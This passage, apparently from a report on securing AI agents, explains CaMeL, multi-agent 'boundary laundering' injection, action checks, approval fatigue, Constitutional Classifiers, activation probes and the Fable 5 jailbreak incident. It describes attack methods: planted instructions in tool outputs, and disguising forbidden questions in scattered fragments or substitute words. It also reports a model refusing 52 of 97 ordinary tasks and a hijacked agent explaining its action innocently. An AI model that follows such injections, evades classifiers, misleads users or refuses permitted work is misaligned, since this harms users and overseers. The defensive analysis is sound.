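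The firm part of CaMeL's protection is that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still affect which planned actions happen. If Maria had also asked for a phone alert whenever something urgent arrived, the newsletter could trigger it by sounding urgent. CaMeL also can't tell whether an email is true, so a forged message from the school could send Tom to the concert on the wrong evening.

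Some requests hardly fit the design. If Maria asks the assistant to deal with whatever is in her inbox, the planning model has to decide what to do before it knows what the messages are about. Such requests make an assistant most useful, and are probably also the most dangerous. According to The Decoder, OpenAI advises against them and tells users to be explicit about what they want.

### When one agent gives orders to another

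Google DeepMind designed CaMeL for a single agent, but developers increasingly use one agent to assign tasks to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when the first agent passes on a task.

Their demonstration uses three agents, all using CaMeL correctly. A user asks for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, which include a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither that agent's planning model nor the coordinating agent's sees this instruction. The coordinating agent's program then pastes the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treats everything in the request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

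They also prove that the problem is general. It applies to any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted text and users can ask an agent to return a tool's output or use it in a call to another tool or agent. In every such hierarchy, some possible request puts the untrusted text into an agent's instructions, where it can shape the agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, keeps data separate from the instruction in every handover. The notification agent's planning model receives only an instruction to send the supplied text to the supplied person, and the program retrieves the text and the name as it runs. The interpreter blocks any handover whose instruction depends on a tool's output.

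To test this, the team adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with planted attacks. Their version combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 attack goals into 949 attack cases per model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
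| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The average of 12.9% comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL and completed 86.6% of the ordinary tasks when no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that training has nearly solved the problem for newer models, because the benchmark's attacks are not tailored to the model, and attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in large-scale tests. Even for the benchmark's own attacks, zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, or one in 250. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so its low attack success rate may be because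 it is too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions.

The zeros for multi-CaMeL are better evidence than GPT-5.5's zero, because the design explains them. However, the team ran every test without rules about data, to avoid choosing them arbitrarily, so the results show that attackers could not add actions to the plan, but not how well such rules would stop a false address for Tom.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two stronger models. Completion falls partly because the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. To get even these results, the team had to add descriptions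 of what every tool returns. The losses are smaller for stronger models, so they may keep shrinking as models improve, but a loss of about 14 points is still hard to justify to a business that has never noticed an attack.

A model's own caution can hinder honest users even more. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, even though no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. If so, it may refuse much less in real use.

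### Checks before an agent acts

Most people's assistants have to handle vague requests, so their makers also put checks on the assistants' actions. A recent example is dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (29 September 2026) presents as always-on agents. Each dot works between conversations, on its own cloud computer and in the apps its user connects, so it might well read the garden centre's newsletter while Maria is asleep. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among their jobs. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, they ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch. That model is newer than any in the CaMeL tests.

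OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes several layers of control. Users decide which apps to connect and what a dot may do without asking, and they can add Custom Rules. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. If Maria had a rule that the dot must ask before writing to more than one person, and the check enforced it, the newsletter would not reach her friends without her approval. This is a form of least privilege in which the user writes the policy, so it works only if Maria thinks of the rule in advance.

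Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), citing OpenAI's help pages, explains that with the password manager 1Password, the user checks the website's address and approves a saved login, and the model never sees the password. Another ChatGPT product gained a similar sign-in feature in August, according to Voorhees's *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. Passwords that users paste into the chat don't have this protection.

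This keeps an attacker from tricking the dot into revealing the password, because the model never has it. It does less to protect the account. After one approval the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so a malicious web page it reads an hour later could misuse the open session without the password. OpenAI requires users to carry out the most sensitive actions themselves, such as changing a password or transferring money. It also designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking.

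OpenAI's Safe Url, a different check, tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and tells the agent to find another way. The attack in the restructuring email depended on such a step, because the attacker could not use the employee's name and address until they left the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the check does not guarantee that a web page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. In June 2026 OpenAI also gave ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a measure against data theft through prompt injection.

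Checks on actions generally need more private information than CaMeL's tags do. To recognise a leak, software has to compare outgoing data with what the user said earlier. Dots have an activity view that lists their actions, which helps Maria notice a strange email but is also a detailed record of her affairs. Xcelcor notes that a setting on personal plans controls whether OpenAI may train on a dot's actions and on data from connected apps. Users currently can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, so Maria would have trouble finding any false information that got into them from a hostile email.

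### The user who approves everything

A request for confirmation protects Maria only if she reads it. People who see too many such requests tend to stop reading them or switch them off, a problem known as approval fatigue.

A check that is too strict for daily use can lead people to turn it off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. By default, Codex had to stop and ask before it did anything outside a restricted area of the computer, and many of those actions were mundane. Frustrated users could switch to a mode called Full Access, which removed all the restrictions.

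OpenAI's answer was Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or denies these actions in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the restricted area and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

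A person reviewing all 720 requests would have had good reason to approve 713 of them and might easily have missed the other seven, whereas three requests are few enough to read. These numbers don't measure how many of the 713 approved actions were bad. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review catches "many" of the actions that people would want stopped, not all of them. The reviewing agent is also a language model, so the same lie may fool both agents.

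For dots, the equivalent choice is in the website settings, where users can make a dot ask before it opens each new site or choose "Always allow", which OpenAI does not recommend. A cautious user will see many requests in the first week. This is how the safeguard is meant to work, and a user who switches to "Always allow" in the second week to stop the requests loses its protection.

Attackers can also try to make the request look harmless. The contest Dziemian describes rewarded attacks the user would not notice, and a hijacked agent may give an innocent explanation for its action. Safe Url handles this fairly well when it shows the user the information that would be sent. Most people in an office would probably approve a confirmation that said only "Submit employee profile to compliance system?"

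### Treating injection as social engineering

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering specific to conversational AI. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", a view David C at the NCSC shares. If that is right, developers should expect attackers to fool an agent sometimes and should limit the harm that can follow.

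In a March 2026 article, OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will falsely claim that a parcel never came. The worker's employer doesn't expect staff to detect every lie, so it caps the refunds each worker can give and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI argues that an agent exposed to strangers should have similar limits. It adds that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

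The last point is convincing, since a filter has no better way to check the restructuring email than Claude had to check the false security firm. OpenAI still trains its models to resist such attacks, and says this training made the agent refuse in most of the cases it knows of. Its engineers also look for combinations of a source, which lets an attacker influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In Maria's case, the newsletter is a source and the ability to send email is a sink. Removing either one stops the attack, even if the newsletter deceives the model.

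The Decoder nevertheless called the comparison with social engineering misleading, and scale is one reason to agree. A con artist who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious. Millions of people use the same model, and an attacker can rehearse on a private copy of the product until the message works half the time. Central control also helps the defender. Willison, whose two-model design CaMeL adopted, welcomed OpenAI's plans for rapid response because the company can look for new attacks across its entire user base, but also noted that this is little comfort to the first victims of a new attack.

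The other reason is that some remedies work on software but not on people. CaMeL divides an agent into one part that reads untrusted text and another that acts without seeing it, which can't be done to a clerk. This gives a guarantee about the plan that staff training could not provide. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has described firm guarantees against injection as "challenging", and they are for an assistant that takes open-ended requests. But for a narrower job, such as sorting email into three folders, a developer who relied on the model's judgement and a confirmation button would be leaving out a protection that already exists.

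Limiting the damage also works better for some kinds of harm than for others. A company can cap refunds at the amount it is willing to lose, but a similar cap on leaked bank statements would help little, because nearly all the harm is done when a thief gets the first copy. Requiring users to make bank transfers themselves is a sensible limit for dots, since few people need an assistant to move money without them. OpenAI can't restrict sending email in the same way, because that is a large part of what Maria wants an assistant for.

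## Constitutional Classifiers: screening conversations as they happen

Limits on an agent's actions don't help when the answer itself is harmful, so developers also screen conversations as they happen. Anthropic has described its system, Constitutional Classifiers, in unusual detail, first in January 2025 and again a year later after rebuilding it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning those that work on the great majority of questions in a field. They were worried about people without scientific training who might want to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Such a person would need detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little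 use to them, but a universal jailbreak would in effect give them a model with no safeguards.

### From written rules to training examples

The constitution is a set of plain-language rules that sort content into permitted and forbidden categories. In the chemical weapons example, a model may list common medicines or explain school chemistry, but may not help someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The classifiers need the permitted categories to avoid blocking ordinary chemistry.

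The team generated training data from the rules using a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse requests. This model wrote questions for every category, then harmless and harmful answers to them. The team expanded the set by translating the examples, rephrasing them and putting them inside known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate new attacks. It also added harmless text collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations. Finally, it trained versions of Claude on the labelled examples.

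Because the examples come from the rules, Anthropic can respond to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting until enough people have misused the model in that way.

One of the two classifiers checks the prompt. It is trained to block forbidden questions and attempts to agree on a code that would make the answer look innocent. The other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. Chat products show answers as the model writes them, so a classifier that needed the finished text would make every user wait.

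Stopping answers midway makes false positives harder to avoid, because a brief rise in the score can cut off a harmless answer even if the score would have fallen again. The team therefore gradually shifted the training from judging the classifier on its score at each token to judging it on the highest score so far, which determines whether an answer is stopped.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

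To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty through the company HackerOne. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find one jailbreak that would get answers to ten CBRN questions. Anthropic told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it earned at least half as many points for detail.

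Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. When the grader required the full detail, no report answered more than five. A programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one tester seem to have found a universal jailbreak.

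The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so no company could have sold it. But participants got more help than a real attacker would, because Anthropic told them after a first submission which answers had counted. Many of the better scores also came from exploiting the grader with very long answers or questions reworded until they were nearly harmless. Anthropic paid out $95,000, far less than a state could spend.

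Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help an attacker, using a model they call illustrative. They treated a weapons project as a series of steps and assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, based on the best participant. For ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. But a jailbreak that works on one question about a chemical probably works better than average on the next question about it, so the true figure could be much higher.

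The second test used classifiers that a company could afford to run. The team built them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, with rules that covered only chemical weapons and a much longer list of permitted content. It then ran jailbreaks automatically, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training data. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded to less than 5%, from 86% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was protected only by its own training.

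In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, these classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. When the team applied the improved method to the full CBRN rules, it blocked about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, so the low refusal rate in the sample is partly due to the classifiers' narrow subject.

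People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38% figure comes from a later system, which those people never attacked. That system was tested with automated attacks, which are a weaker test because they recombine known techniques.

### Judging the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in the 2025 design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long, harmless text and have the model reassemble the question, so the input classifier found nothing to block. An attacker could also have the model answer in substitute words or riddles. Because the output classifier did not receive the question, it could not interpret them.

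These disguises also made the model less capable, so an attacker who uses them gets worse scientific answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that somebody could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then checks each new part of the answer together with the prompt. If the prompt tells the model to call a reagent a food flavouring, the classifier can use that instruction to interpret the recipe. Anthropic could use its existing input classifier without special training. However, running a model of that size on every answer took 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

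### A cheap screen before a costly classifier

To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues arranged classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can flag more exchanges than necessary, because a flag only triggers a second check, which the user doesn't notice. In the first version, it passed on about 10% of traffic.

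In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the thousands of intermediate numbers a language model computes while processing each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The formula is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. The paper estimates that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

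Probes are trained on labels that cover whole conversations, which causes a problem when conversations share an opening. Two can begin with the same harmless chemistry question before one turns to weapons and the other to homework. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that question at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, which lets it score the opening as harmless in both cases. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag.

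When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score conversations without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic.

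The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here means one that got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' attempts | Real queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
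| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the last design needs less computation. Assuming the first design still adds about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the last would add less than 1%.

The improvement in refusal rate is smaller than in the paper's headline comparison (0.05% against 0.38% in 2025), because the older design refused only 0.073% by 2026. The final system also refuses more than the two designs before it. Scientists may account for some of these extra refusals, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

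The final system is probably more robust than the first design, but the test results alone don't establish it. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, but none that answered all eight questions. If the final system were no better than the first design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the models being protected and, for some systems, in the questions and rewards.

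Paid volunteers may also be less capable than real attackers. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants together, because it might face more sophisticated attackers than they could simulate. In October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met the goal. A well-funded attacker could presumably build a similar system.

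### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations in a day, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious conversations and flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 99 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags are correct.

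If employees spent five minutes on each flag, they would need about 840 hours to review a single day's flags. They would also read the conversations of 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

Suppose the service adds a second classifier that examines only the flagged conversations, keeping 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
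| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Still flagged after the second | about 94 | about 100 | 48% |

The service now misses about six malicious conversations instead of one, but nearly half of the conversations it flags are malicious, and two employees could review all the flags in a day.

The result assumes that the two classifiers make errors independently, so that the second is as accurate on conversations the first flagged as on other conversations of the same kind, malicious or harmless. This assumption fails when both make the same mistake for the same reason. For example, a toxicology student's question about how nerve agents affect the body may set off the first classifier because of its vocabulary, and a second classifier trained on the same examples may well react to the same words. If the second classifier kept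 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

A cascade blocks a request only when both stages flag it, so errors that the stages share mainly hurt honest users. If the two classifiers are similar, the second tends to confirm the first one's false flags as well as its true ones. The second stage never sees an attack that the first one misses, so it can't catch that attack even if its blind spots are different. When several safeguards instead run side by side and any of them can block a request, a shared blind spot lets attacks through.

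Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, which supports pairing different kinds of screen. But the team measured the correlation on jailbreak attempts, whereas the number of false flags depends on how far the screens agree about harmless requests.

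At the rates from Anthropic's shadow deployment, 550,000 of 10 million exchanges would go to the second stage and 5,000 would be refused. The second stage would refuse slightly under 1% of the exchanges it received, close to the figure in the example. If 100 of the 10 million exchanges were malicious, at least 4,900 of the 5,000 refusals would fall on harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a flag. Losing one answer would annoy a chemistry student, but losing an account is much worse, and a company that closed accounts on this evidence would be wrong at least 98% of the time.

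Some developers accept more false flags as a safety margin, blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. In the example, a first stage that flagged 1% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1% would produce about 100,000 false flags a day and catch at most one more malicious conversation.

### Probes for hacking requests

Weapons chemistry is relatively easy for a classifier to screen, because few honest people need instructions for purifying a restricted chemical. Computer security is harder. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that check prompts to its Gemini models for requests to help with hacking. The main test compared several probes with Gemini models instructed to act as classifiers.

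The probe selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. It missed 8.6% of plain requests for help with an attack, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When another model had rewritten the attack requests as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. Flash also flagged more than twice as many harmless security questions as the probe.

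Kramár and colleagues accounted for the base-rate problem when they set the threshold for a flag. In their measure of error, a false flag on ordinary traffic weighs ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false flag on a harmless security question. They argue that real attacks are very rare, that ordinary users should almost never trigger a flag, and that occasional flags on harmless security questions are acceptable. This weighting spares the general public from false flags but exposes security professionals to more of them, because their work requires asking the model these questions.

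Long prompts caused a different problem. A simple probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks that the team placed in very long inputs of mostly harmless code, because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens diluted the scores of a few bad sentences. Using the highest score instead can cause false flags, since every extra token is another chance for a false spike. One probe of that type flagged 82% of long harmless inputs. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which reduced missed attacks in long inputs to 3% and false flags to 1.2%.

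In Google's cascade, unlike Anthropic's, the probe can decide clear cases by itself. A low score lets the prompt through, a high score counts as a detection, and only prompts with scores in between go to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model Flash gave fewer weighted errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

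Later work has made probes better at locating harm within a session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. A language model first divided long working sessions into passages and labelled each one harmful or harmless. Because each passage has its own label, the probe can learn to flag a harmful request but not the model's refusal that follows. The probe also keeps a running memory of the session, so an earlier message can change how it scores a later one.

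At a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a set of difficult examples, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages. Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text instead, detected 72.7%. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. At that rate, 10 million sessions would produce 56,000 false flags, so a company would still need a second screening stage. The language models did better than the probe on standalone requests when few false flags were allowed.

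The team also replayed attacks that an automated system had used successfully against Beam. The share of all attack attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacking system had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt. For 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still went unflagged.

### What monitoring costs in practice

A probe adds little arithmetic, but Alfano and colleagues found that running one on a live service still slows it or requires more chips. They served Beam on four graphics processors, the chips that run large models, and held back each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the four chips, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth chip reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but that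 meant using a quarter more chips for about the same output.

A company can avoid the delay by not waiting for the score. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that can run probes on live traffic either way. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop an answer before the next token. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and only observes. If it falls behind, the software by default discards some of its data instead of slowing the answer. An asynchronous probe is therefore good enough for gathering evidence about an account, but it can't be relied on to stop a harmful answer partway through.

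Screening also uses private data. A classifier or probe has to process every conversation, though nobody has to store or read the text. Developing one can require training on users' conversations. Google trained its probes partly on user traffic with personal information removed, and over half of the conversations in Reflection AI's training set came from deployed use. Alfano and colleagues found that harm was harder to detect in deployed use than in their synthetic conversations, so developers have a reason to want customers' data even when a model can write training examples.

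### Monitoring the model itself

Developers also monitor internal activity for misbehaviour by the model, not just by its users. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Some of this research aims to detect misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

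Developers can read the reasoning a model writes out, but this may become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many newer ones are poorly understood.

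OpenAI uses a cascade for the same purpose. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, first with activation probes, then with a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation and finally people. Probes suit the first stage because they need little enough computation to run on everything, and a mistake there usually leads only to a second look. None of these screens can recognise a harmful project from a single conversation if the user has spread it over many sessions with nothing suspicious in any one of them.

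## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with stricter classifiers than it had put on any earlier model. Three days later it withdrew the model from every customer, because researchers at Amazon had got past the safeguards and the US government had responded with an export-control order. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Neither the company nor the government had a rule for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market, and much of the argument in June was about that.

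### From release to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on the same day as Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Only members of Project Glasswing received Mythos 5. The programme gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models so that they can find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers.

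At launch, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that, according to the model's documentation, the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and for longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic also said that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible.

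The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, and gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. CNAS notes that the Commerce Department had never before used its export powers to restrict an AI model.

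The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address and a payment card don't show citizenship, and when people reach Claude through a reseller or another company's app, Anthropic may not know who they are. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to collect passports or equivalent proof from a very large number of customers within hours. Even then, checking nationality would not have been a reliable way to prevent misuse, since it would have excluded a French hospital's security staff while admitting an American criminal.

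On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Congress had not created an approval process for AI models.

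### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets a classifier's blocking threshold below the score at which harmful requests begin, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The classifier therefore also blocks a band of requests that the company knows are probably harmless, called the safety margin.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (plainly harmless) to 100 (plainly harmful), and the dangerous ones score 60 or more. If it blocks requests that score 60 or above, an attacker can get an answer to a request that scores 70 by rewording it to take 15 points off. A threshold of 40 would block the reworded request. The same trick would still work on requests that score between 40 and 55, but those were probably harmless anyway. At a threshold of 20, the attacker would have to take more than 50 points off, but the classifier would also block honest requests that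 score between 20 and 60.

A genuine jailbreak can therefore give an attacker almost nothing if it gets no further than the margin. According to Anthropic, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was of this kind.

The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. The underlying model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a missed request could do more harm than before. Anthropic could have waited for more precise classifiers, but it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available and accepted that the extra false positives would frustrate users.

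It also made each false positive less disruptive. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Honest users usually prefer a weaker answer to a refusal, so customers will probably tolerate a wider margin. But the arrangement protects only against the additional help Fable 5 would give, because an attacker still gets whatever Opus 4.8 can and will provide.

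Some of Fable 5's safeguards at first worked without notifying the user. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 11 June, Anthropic apologised and said that requests triggering these safeguards would now also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It had chosen hidden safeguards because attackers can probe visible ones, so visible ones have to be robust and take longer to build. Hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The apology was right, in part because a customer who gets a worse answer without knowing why may rely on it.

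Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This upper bound is much higher than the refusal rate of its weapons classifiers, although those classifiers covered fewer subjects and a session can contain many requests. The average also does not show how the triggers were distributed among users. If security staff accounted for 3% of sessions, every one of their sessions could trigger a fallback and the average could still be below 5%.

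### Four kinds of cyber request

After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a client's network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it has good reason to trust |
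| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging a program | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Defenders also carry out some of the prohibited activities, such as testing whether an intruder could evade detection software. Anthropic blocks these activities anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders.

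The high-risk category covers most of the work the GTG-1002 hackers claimed to be doing when they posed as a security firm. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which the model cannot establish from the conversation. For Fable 5, the company therefore stopped trying to judge such claims and turns away honest testers as well as impostors, at least until it can verify testers some other way.

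Searching for a vulnerability is low-risk if other widely available models or tools can find it. If only Fable 5 can find it, the search is high-risk and the classifiers should block it. This distinction makes sense as policy, but a classifier will struggle to apply it. Someone who asks a model to examine a file doesn't know which kind of flaw it contains, so the request reads the same either way. A classifier that checks the model's answer can detect the flaw, but it would also need to determine whether a competitor's model would have found it. A flaw's category can also change whenever a competitor releases a better model.

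These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, so the customer who wants five hundred messages to pensioners would not be a cyber case. Anthropic uses separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects.

### What the government feared

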